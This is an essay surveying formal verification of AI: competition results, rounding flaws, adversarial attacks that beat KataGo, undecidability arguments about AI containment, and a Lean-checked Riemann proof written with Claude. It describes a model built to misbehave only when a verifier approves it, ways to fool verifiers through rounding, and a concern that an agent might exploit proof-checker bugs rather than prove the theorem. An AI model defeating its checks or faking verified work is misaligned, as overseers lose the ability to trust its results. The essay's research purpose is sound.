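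General systems are far larger. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, ran an open language model with 27 billion parameters on local hardware. That model has nearly 200 times as many parameters as VGG16 and about 350,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, although their developers seldom publish parameter counts.

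Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it for that purpose, but this makes it less accurate. One set of competition problems used some of the best networks trained this way for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 labelled 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would keep their correct label under any such change. For changes of up to 8/255, which are still small, the figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

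### What the properties leave out

Nobody can write "contains a pedestrian" as a formula over pixels, so verifiers cannot prove that a car's camera system recognises pedestrians. They instead check that small changes to a particular picture do not change its label. One benchmark in the competition is closer to the physical world because it moves a robot's camera instead of altering pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

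A proof may also cover only part of the system. The sentence filters in the competition are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network. The 662 refutations do not necessarily show that the filters fail on real sentences, because a misclassified list may not correspond to any sentence that a person would write.

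Even ACAS Xu's properties, which concern physical quantities directly, describe single pieces of advice. They do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, which depends on a series of decisions, how the pilot or autopilot responds, and what the other aircraft does. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a second competition, in which verifiers must analyse the network together with the machine it controls. The verifiers start from a range of possible states, calculate bounds that cover every action the network might output and every state that could follow, and repeat. These bounds usually include some states that could never occur, and such states accumulate from one step to the next.

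One of its 12 benchmarks is a relative of ACAS Xu that advises on climbing and descending. Every second, one of nine small networks gives new advice, which the pilot can follow with different accelerations. The two aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This requirement is much closer to what passengers care about, but the model assumes that the other aircraft flies level on a fixed course, so a proof would not cover one that turned or climbed.

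Another benchmark is a cruise controller with five layers of 20 units. The car in front brakes, and for the next five seconds the controller has to keep a distance of at least 10 metres plus however far its own car travels in 1.4 seconds, for a total of 52 metres at 30 metres per second. Each car's starting speed can vary by only 0.2 metres per second. A successful proof would cover five seconds of one manoeuvre, provided the equations for the cars are accurate.

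Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that proofs about a model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. They consider large general models very difficult to verify directly, because the models are so large and lack specifications, and prefer to verify simpler components around them.

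A proof can cover more of a system's behaviour when the system has fewer inputs. One set of competition problems concerned safety in simple control tasks with two to six inputs, and the property had to hold over the system's entire operating range. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and refuting it in six. Proofs can therefore come close to answering the engineer's real question about narrow systems, but mainly for those that measure a few physical quantities. A narrow system that takes images as input has many of the same specification problems as a general one.

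### Rounding errors

Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but computer chips round them. The common 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216 (2²⁴). Adding 1 to that number gives 16,777,216 again after rounding, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. A property that holds by a very small margin in the proof may fail in the deployed network.

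Attackers could exploit this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite two 2021 papers, one by Jia and Rinard and one by Zombori and colleagues, on how to fool verifiers that ignore rounding. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic to save time. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated if the error passed a threshold, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks did not guarantee a correct answer.

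Rounding also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that were within a small tolerance of the requirements, so two verifiers could in principle give opposite answers to the same problem and both receive credit. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly inside the input region, and the organisers ran it on a fixed version of standard software to check whether the output violated the property. Ladner and colleagues note that this software also rounds, so borderline cases could still give different results on other systems. Some verifiers allow for rounding in their proofs. PyRAT, which came third, does so when it runs on an ordinary processor.

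### Networks written from a specification

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided the rounding problem by choosing networks with very simple weights. They gave a language model a plain-language specification, such as the checksum rule for card numbers, and the model wrote a short program that set every weight of a small network without using training data. If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, and the absolute values of the terms each unit adds total at most 2²⁴, 32-bit arithmetic computes every intermediate sum exactly. The order of addition therefore doesn't affect the result, and a proof about the formula also holds for the running network. The same argument applies to simple binary fractions.

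In this way they proved 12 of 15 networks exactly correct on every input of a stated domain, each in about a minute of computing or less. The checksum network can take any of 10¹⁶ card numbers as input, too many to try one by one. But its running totals can take only 145 states, so a program could cover all the numbers in a tenth of a second. Another network, which gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, was at first wrong for every date because the language model had got one constant wrong. The network was exact once the researchers corrected that constant.

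The proofs also show where a network stops working. One network that finds the shortest path through a graph passed every test on graphs of up to 200 points, but the proof showed that it is correct only for distances up to 4,096. For anything longer, it outputs 4,096 without warning. The researchers correctly predicted that, in a chain of links each of length 5, the first error would come at the 820th link.

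To compare proof with testing, they made small changes to the networks' weights, one weight at a time. Tests on 20,000 random inputs missed 42 of the 567 changes that introduced an error, while the proofs caught all 567. They then generated 30 new specifications and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5, a general model made by Anthropic. They proved 25 of the first attempts exactly correct, and nobody had to trust Claude to accept those proofs. The other five were tax calculators, which came within 11 cents of the right answer at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million.

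Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a complete specification, and that someone who has one can usually write an ordinary program instead. They also point out that it would certify an outdated tax schedule just as readily as a current one. Developers mostly train neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects, where nobody can write down the rule.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

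One of the 12 networks plays tic-tac-toe, and a computer checked all 1,264 games that could arise and confirmed that the network never loses. Go has far too many possible games to check this way. Otherwise, a Go program looks ideal for verification, since it has one task, exact rules and a result that a computer can score.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary could look up how KataGo would respond to each move it considered. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when KataGo looked ahead far enough to be superhuman.

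The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a group of stones that closes into a loop. KataGo misjudges how much danger the loop is in, and the adversary captures it. The adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to use the strategy themselves.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developer, who began adding loop positions to its training in December 2022. For the second, the researchers put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of network KataGo uses. They then trained new adversaries against each defended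 program. The table gives the defender's look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move. KataGo needs about 64 visits to be superhuman.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on loop positions, December 2023 version | Exploits a rule against repeating positions | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same defence, May 2024 version | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
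| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Loop, from a fresh adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. The program that went through nine rounds usually beat all the adversaries it had trained against, and more look-ahead almost eliminated its losses to the fresh adversary. But each defended program lost heavily to at least one new attack, and nearly all of these attacks were variations on the loop that a human could easily have handled. The fresh adversary needed less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it attacked.

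Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Their results date from June 2024 and do not cover later versions of KataGo.

These defeats show that a narrow system can have a serious weakness even when its average performance is far above the human level. They do not refute Aguirre's point about scope, because KataGo kept playing Go while it lost. KataGo played an enormous number of games in training, but almost all were against itself, so they were not a random sample of what an attacker would try. "Never loses to an amateur" is also much harder to prove than the properties in the competition, since it covers whole games against every possible opponent. An engineer could easily guarantee that KataGo makes only legal moves, but that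 would not have prevented any of these losses.

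## Do theorems show that general systems cannot be verified?

Some problems in the 2026 competition went unsolved because the verifiers ran out of time, and a faster program may solve them. Several researchers argue that general systems face a limit that no faster program can remove. They rely on theorems about the limits of proof and computation that logicians proved between the 1930s and the 1950s. Nobody disputes those theorems, but it is much less clear that they apply to the AI systems people build, or that they separate general systems from narrow ones.

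### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a company sells a program called Checker. Given the code of any other program, Checker always answers "safe" or "unsafe", and it is always right. An unsafe program is one that would at some point delete the user's files. A programmer can then write a program called Contrary, which works as follows:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs Checker on that code.
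3. If Checker answers "safe", it deletes the user's files. If Checker answers "unsafe", it prints "hello" and stops.

If Checker answers "safe", Contrary deletes the files, so the answer is wrong. If Checker answers "unsafe", Contrary prints a greeting and does no harm, so the answer is also wrong. If Checker runs forever without answering, Contrary never reaches the third step and is harmless, but the customer never finds out. Checker therefore cannot exist as advertised. Improving it would not help, because the programmer could write a new Contrary around the improved version.

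Contrary is easy to program to obtain its own code. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that a running program can copy its code from the computer's memory. They describe an AI model that obtains its own code in the same way and runs the verifier on it. The model behaves like a useful one on nearly every input, but misbehaves on one input if the verifier approves the model.

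Programs less contrived than Contrary cause the same problem. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, summarises an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that judging whether a program will ever do harm is as hard as judging whether a program will ever stop. The second task is called the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program and every input. Suppose a program runs some other program, *M*, and deletes the user's files if *M* finishes. It is safe only if *M* never finishes. *M* might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To judge whether the files are safe, Checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

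### What Rice's theorem rules out

In a theorem published in 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns a program's behaviour, such as whether it ever deletes a file, and not its text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the theorem to generality and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent is an AGI.

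Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it does not show that any particular program cannot be verified. Anyone can read a one-line program that prints "hello" and prove that it never deletes a file. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) makes the same point about an agent that takes no actions, which obviously follows any reasonable set of rules. The programs that people care about lie between these and Contrary, and the theorem gives no information about which of them an engineer could prove safe.

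Checker also fails only because it has to answer yes or no. If it may answer "don't know", a reliable checker is easy to write. It searches for a proof of safety for an hour, answers "safe" if it finds one, and otherwise answers "don't know". The competition's verifiers work much like this. A customer who installs only the programs that pass will never install an unsafe one. By Rice's theorem, such a checker must miss some safe programs, but whether it misses any that people want depends on how they write their programs.

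### Designs that must stop

Melo and colleagues build on this freedom. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, and propose that developers instead start from components proven to behave well and combine them only in ways that preserve that behaviour. Even a small set of components then yields an unlimited number of systems that are safe by construction.

They also want every AI system to be certain to stop after a finite number of steps. One pass through an ordinary neural network meets this requirement because it consists of a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, so an engineer could in principle run the network on all of them and apply a "judge", a program that accepts or rejects each output. Whether the network is safe is then decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers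 the question correctly, however long that takes.

The number of possible inputs is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 160 bits, which allows about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ combinations. Checking them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10²² years. Yet three verifiers settled each ACAS Xu problem in under two minutes, because they dealt with whole regions of inputs at once.

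Melo and colleagues prefer to run the judge while the system is in use, which avoids the search. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one that the judge is known to accept. The proof is very short, since every output either has passed the judge or is the harmless substitute. The proof holds for any network that always finishes, including a large language model. But the guarantee depends on how good the judge is, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. They also note that someone could build a harmful system around an approved model by translating a forbidden request into an acceptable one and translating the answer back.

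A language model might never produce the marker that ends its answer, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent, however, calls the model repeatedly in a loop that may have no such limit, so a judge that examines single answers gives no guarantee about the entire run. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state that no input can make it leave. In the 2024 preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they suggest limiting the work of checking a system to a number of steps such as 2⁸⁰, which would take two weeks on a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second. They also suggest about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

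If a system stops, an algorithm could answer the question, but they do not claim that the system is therefore safe.

### The case against general systems

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the most direct argument that people can certify narrow systems but not general ones. He describes narrow AI as working within a decidable theory, in which an algorithm can settle every question. His example is the theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, for which the logician Alfred Tarski found such an algorithm. No formula in this theory defines the whole numbers, so the theory cannot encode statements about programs or about itself.

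He argues that an AGI must be able to carry out any computation, so any theory that adequately describes it must contain the arithmetic of whole numbers. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent theory contains this arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, some true statements cannot be proved in it. Whichever theory an engineer chooses, some safe systems cannot be proved safe in that theory.

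He has two answers to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that an algorithm can check any one finite system by exhaustive search, but thinks an AGI needs a guarantee that covers every finite configuration it might become. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists"), whether the statement holds in all finite structures. The proof turns a program into a statement that holds in some finite structure exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that could decide this for every statement would also solve the halting problem.

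He also answers that checking even one finite system can be hopelessly slow. He compares it to chess, which has finitely many positions, about 10⁴⁴ by his figure, but far too many for any computer to search.

The argument for needing a guarantee over all configurations depends on what happens when a system rewrites itself. Let Φ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and let *P* be a safety property. Gumbau Mezquita considers whether a version keeps its status, meaning that it and its successor either both have *P* or both lack it. He makes three assumptions:

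- What the next version does depends only on what the current version does, and not on how its code is worded.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

Keeping its status is then a property of the current version's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can compute in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change, unless the system has stopped changing what it does. In his terms, a system that has stopped is no longer general, so "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever".

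### Where the argument goes too far

The conclusion does not follow from the theorem as it stands, as Gumbau Mezquita's own example shows. A program there is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the change discards every answer except the one for input 0. Any safe program becomes unsafe in one step, so someone who knows that the current version is safe also knows that the next version will be unsafe. The undecidable question is whether the current version is safe, and Rice's theorem already covers that.

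Other rules do make the prediction impossible. Suppose the current program takes a number *n*, runs some other program *M* for *n* steps, and reports "finished" or "still running". The current program is harmless whatever *M* is. Suppose the changed program goes through these reports one by one and deletes the user's files if it ever finds "finished". The changed program is safe only if *M* never stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every *M*. Developers who let a system rewrite itself without restriction therefore cannot have an automatic test that correctly approves or rejects every change.

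A system can keep changing forever and still have a permanent guarantee, provided that the guarantee depends on a part that does not change. Suppose a Go program retrains its network every night, and a fixed piece of code outside the network replaces any illegal move with a pass. An engineer can prove once that the program will never make an illegal move, however the network changes. Gumbau Mezquita grants that his theorem may not apply if developers permit only certain changes, though he adds that the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

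Rice's theorem also does not distinguish narrow systems from general ones. KataGo is written in a general programming language, and the theorem covers all programs in that language, so no algorithm can correctly check every possible Go-playing program either. A web browser can run any JavaScript program, which gives it the full computing power that Gumbau Mezquita attributes to an AGI, but nobody would call it intelligent. Microprocessors can also run any program, yet engineers use formal proof in designing them, as Jilk discusses. They can show that a chip adds correctly without knowing what software its owner will run.

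Many general models have fixed weights between releases, and a limit on the length of an answer makes each answer a finite calculation. Such a model has stopped changing in Gumbau Mezquita's sense, so by his criterion it is narrow, even if it can write poetry and software. His own result then permits an algorithm to verify it, as one fixed system on one fixed machine. The obstacle is the amount of computation required, but engineers have verified many small networks even though the problem is NP-complete.

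An agent can be hard to verify even if its weights are fixed. It can keep notes and write and run programs, so what it does next week may depend on what it wrote today. Its developers can still treat the agent, its notes and its tools as one large program with a limit on its running time, but a proof would have to cover every possible history, and the number of histories grows with every step.

### Who checks the checker?

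Every guarantee so far has assumed that the checker works. Yampolskiy (2016) questions this assumption in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. He argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as whatever checked it, and that each checker needs checking in turn, without end. He calls this limit unverifiability and concludes that confidence in a proof or program can approach certainty but never reach it. He cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and a computer-generated proof that fills 200 terabytes. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) uses the same idea in a broader argument that people cannot control advanced AI.

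This regress is a good reason to distrust the phrase "100% guarantee", but it applies to narrow systems too, because the software that verifies them can contain errors. Engineers reduce the risk, but do not eliminate it, by keeping the final checker simple and running several independent checkers.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress is worse for general systems. If one AGI supervises another, the supervisor is also a self-modifying system that nobody can certify in advance, and a third AGI that watches the supervisor has the same problem. He rejects weaker supervisors because they can observe only part of what the system does. For any verifier that judges a system by a finite set of its outputs, he constructs a system that behaves well on that set and badly everywhere else.

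That is a fair description of testing, and KataGo's losses show that the gap between tested and untested inputs can matter in practice. But he is wrong to claim that every verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of the behaviour, because a verifier can read the weights as well as observe the outputs. The proof that the small example network's output never exceeds 3 took a few lines of arithmetic and covered infinitely many inputs.

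Haider describes a related obstacle for a system that acts only when it can prove that the result will be good, and that must therefore verify a more powerful version of itself before building it. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness. The system therefore cannot prove that everything its successor will derive by the same rules is true, so it cannot give the successor blanket approval. It could still prove something more specific, for example that all of the successor's actions pass through a fixed filter.

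### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Another theorem involves human ability, so it is more relevant to the claim that guarantees weaken near the human level. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that can either answer a question or return "don't know", and define three properties.

| Property | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Whenever the system gives an answer, the answer is correct |
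| Trusted | Some group of people assume that the system is accurate |
| Human-level | The system has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution |

They prove that no system can have all three. In the simplest version of the proof, *A* is a system that always responds in finite time, and *G* is a program that runs *A* on the question "Does *G* always finish?" If *A* answers yes, *G* loops forever. If *A* gives any other response, *G* stops immediately.

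Suppose that *A* is accurate. It cannot answer yes, because *G* would then loop forever and the answer would be wrong. So *G* stops, and *A* cannot answer no either. It must output "don't know". But people who trust *A* can follow this reasoning and conclude that *G* stops. They have solved a problem that *A* cannot solve, so *A* is not human-level. Training a new version of *A* on this example does not help, because there is another *G* for the new version.

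Real computers have limited time and memory, and the later version of the paper, by Panigrahy and Sharan, includes a theorem for the case of limited time. For any number of steps *T*, they construct a program that has a short proof that it will not stop within *T* steps. An accurate *A* must output "don't know" for this program unless *A* itself runs for almost *T* steps. If *T* is a million billion, a person who trusts *A* needs only a few lines of reasoning to show that the program will not stop within *T* steps, while *A* needs nearly a million billion steps.

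They extend the result to planning, and to checking whether one point in a network connects to another or whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also loosen the accuracy requirement. Even if *A* only has to give probabilities within 0.25 of the truth, some program provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but *A* always declines to answer when asked about it.

How much this matters depends mostly on the definition of human-level, under which a single failure disqualifies a system. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They show that some failures exist, but not how common they are. Every failure they construct involves a program that runs *A* on a question about itself. They suggest, somewhat speculatively, that such programs may not be far-fetched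 once systems are general enough for other software to call them routinely.

The theorem also does not show that people have an ability that machines lack. A second AI system that assumed *A* was accurate could follow the same reasoning and solve the problem. And a person can be in *A*'s position. If a program were written to take a particular mathematician's prediction of whether it would finish and do the opposite, she could not predict correctly, but a colleague who trusted her could. The people's proof in the theorem assumes that *A* is accurate, so their conclusion about *G* may be wrong if *A* is not accurate.

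The theorem covers any system that can be written as a program, whether general or narrow, including a tool that only checks whether programs finish. For such a tool, an occasional "don't know" about a strange program is acceptable.

### Does scope cost certainty?

None of these theorems says how much certainty a system loses as it becomes more general. Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposed a formula for it. He defined the certainty *C* of a system as 1 minus its probability of error on its worst input. He defined its scope *S* as *K*(inputs) + *K*(outputs), where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a full description of something. He conjectured that a single constant *k*, less than 1, limits every sufficiently expressive AI system:

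*C* × *S* ≤ *k*

If this were true, a system with a very broad scope could never be certain to avoid errors, however well its developers built it. Floridi contrasted a single-digit calculator, which has high certainty and small scope, with GPT-4, which has low certainty and large scope. He conjectured the formula without proving it, and suspected it would turn out to be only a pattern engineers observe in practice.

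The conjecture is false in its published form. Immediato (2025) disproved it in *No Universal Hyperbola* for both standard versions of Kolmogorov complexity. In one version, every description takes at least one bit, so *S* is at least 2. Any system with a certainty of at least one half then has a product of at least 1, which exceeds *k*. Floridi's own example of a calculator violates the conjecture. The word "expressive" might exclude a calculator, but Immediato argues that this would also exclude the simple, reliable systems the conjecture was supposed to explain.

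For the other version, Immediato constructs a system that is always correct and has arbitrarily complex outputs. A lookup table is enough. For example, a program could store a million random ten-digit numbers and return the one at whichever position the user requests. It would never make a mistake, and describing its set of outputs would typically take more than ten million bits. A larger table gives a larger product, so raising *k* would not make the formula true.

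The lookup table also reveals a problem with the measure of scope. The table does one trivial job, but the formula gives it an enormous scope. A chatbot that accepts and produces any text of up to a million characters does almost any job, yet the set of all such texts takes only one line to describe, so the formula gives the chatbot a tiny scope. Kolmogorov complexity measures how irregular a set is, which has little to do with how many kinds of task a system can handle. Someone may find a better measure for which a trade-off holds. Until then, Floridi's idea describes a common experience among engineers but is not evidence that the experience is unavoidable.

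### Actions and their consequences

Jilk models an agent as a procedure that chooses its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. A set of rules divides the possible histories into good and bad ones. By Rice's theorem, no automatic procedure can determine for every agent whether it always keeps to the rules. Jilk's final objection does not depend on the theorem. He allows that people could prove that a particular agent always keeps to the rules, but they would have to repeat the proof whenever they changed its code. For an agent that learns, the proof would have to cover every sequence of observations it might learn from.

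Like Melo and colleagues, he therefore considers a separate program that inspects each proposed action and replaces it if it breaks the rules. Engineers would need to verify this program only once, even if the agent kept learning. The rules would have to forbid tampering with the program and cover the creation of new agents, but whether an arbitrary new agent will follow the rules is again undecidable. Requiring every new agent to use the same inspecting program might solve this, but it would restrict what kinds of agent the original can build.

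All of this concerns actions, but people care about outcomes. A proof can cover a program's behavior up to the signals it sends to motors or the internet. To show that those signals lead to good results, an engineer needs a model of the world. Even good physical models can predict only a limited time ahead, as the motion of three bodies under gravity shows, and models of human behavior are much worse. Jilk concludes that nobody can absolutely guarantee good outcomes in the physical world.

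He gives the example of the rule "never kill a human". A designer can list weapons, poisons and other ways of killing, but the list will never be complete, and an agent that gains from a death may find a method not on it. The designer can instead forbid the agent to cause a death, but then has to define "cause", which raises difficult questions of responsibility and risk.

Some researchers make verification easier by applying it only to the part of an agent that makes high-level decisions. Jilk answers with a deliberately silly design in which one component always outputs "choose a good action", as its developers can easily prove. The agent then has provably good intentions, but its actions depend entirely on its other components.

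Proofs about narrow systems have the same gap, because these systems also act in the world. But a model for collision avoidance needs to cover only two aircraft over a short period, and engineers can compare it with flight records. Jilk accepts that verifying an abstract model can be useful for a system in a narrow, regulated domain. Verifying an agent that can hire people, write software and send messages to anyone would require a model of how all those people and programs will respond, and nobody knows how to write one.

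## Can the work be checked when the system cannot?

People can still check a single answer despite these theorems, and for a problem like factoring, checking takes far less work than finding the answer. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each following prime takes 24 divisions, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. For a 100-digit number with two 50-digit prime factors, the same search could take more than 10⁴⁷ divisions, but multiplying the factors by hand would take only about 2,500 one-digit multiplications. Much faster factoring methods exist, but even the best published ones for ordinary computers take far longer than the multiplication.

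Proofs are also harder to find than to check. If a mathematician has ten plausible next steps at every line, there are 10³⁰ possible arguments of 30 lines, and perhaps only a few of them work. Someone checking a finished proof only has to follow its 30 lines.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Whether P and NP are the same class is an open question, so nobody has proved that checking solutions is easier than finding them for NP as a whole. If the classes were the same and the algorithm for solving NP problems were fast in practice, computers could find short proofs about as easily as they check them. The checks would still be valid, but they would save less work.

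The answers to many questions are also slow to check. Confirming that a chess move is the best available can take about as much searching as finding it.

### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found in about six weeks with the company's general model, Claude. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied crucial steps towards the end. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he published no human-readable version because a machine-generated draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. He instead released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a formal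 proof.

Nobody has verified Claude, and language models make mistakes in mathematics. But the next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Human referees have struggled to check much shorter proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*. Hales then set out to produce a formal proof that a computer could check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that this took about 20 work-years and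 500,000 lines. People wrote that proof by hand, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### How the kernel works

Lean has two layers. The large outer layer helps authors write proofs by filling in routine steps and expanding abbreviations, and it translates the result into a very small formal language. The kernel, a much smaller program, then checks the translated proof one step at a time.

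Suppose a proof needs the fact that 12 is even. Mathlib might contain the theorem "for every whole number *n*, if 4 divides *n*, then 2 divides *n*", and an earlier line might have established that 4 divides 12. The author applies the theorem to that line. The kernel puts 12 in place of *n*, confirms that the theorem's condition matches the earlier line, and accepts "2 divides 12". If the earlier line had instead established that 4 divides 16, it would not match the condition and the kernel would reject the step.

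Every chain of such steps ends in an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean lets authors leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, but this adds an extra axiom to the list of those the theorem depends on. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found only Lean's three standard axioms in the list for that proof.

The kernel only checks proofs, so it needs no mathematical insight and works the same way whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. If a mistake by the author or a bug in the outer layer produces a false step, a correct kernel will reject it.

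The kernel itself can have bugs, however. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. He has not seen an agent do this without explicit instructions. Lean users had long protected themselves by running several checkers written by different people, reasoning that independent programs are unlikely to share a bug.

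Breitner wanted a checker with a proof of its own reliability, and the result was con-leche. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) explains that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a mathematical model built from sets, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is inconsistent. De Moura, who created Lean, warns that the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm.

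### What the certification established

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, listed four questions to ask whenever someone says that Lean has checked a theorem. It appeared eight days before Alpöge's announcement, and the certification provided answers to all four questions.

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the conjecture? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
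| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same proof file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the theorem matched it |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted it |

The checkers worked on an exported file containing only the proof, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not interfere. The file was about 62 gigabytes and held the product of six weeks of research. Sutherland reports that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, took 28 minutes to check it with 80 processor threads. Con-leche took just over three minutes with 64 threads, or about three and a half hours of total processor time.

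An older version of con-leche had in effect returned "don't know" because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version could handle the definition.

Claude wrote con-leche, one of the programs that checked Claude's Riemann proof. Claude Code also ran the checks for Sutherland and for Rubinstein, who repeated the work at the University of Waterloo and found no errors (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). But Lean's official kernel, which had checked the proof of con-leche's reliability, also accepted the Riemann proof, as did other checkers that people had built. A flaw in Claude would have had to get past all of these programs. Anyone who doubts that Claude Code reported the results honestly can download the file and run a checker on their own computer.

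### What people still had to confirm

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's version fits on one line. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number *s*, if

ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1,

then the real part of *s* is ½. The negative even numbers are the well-known "trivial" zeros that Riemann's conjecture leaves out. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. A mathematician can read this in a minute, though it also depends on Mathlib's definitions of the complex numbers and the zeta function.

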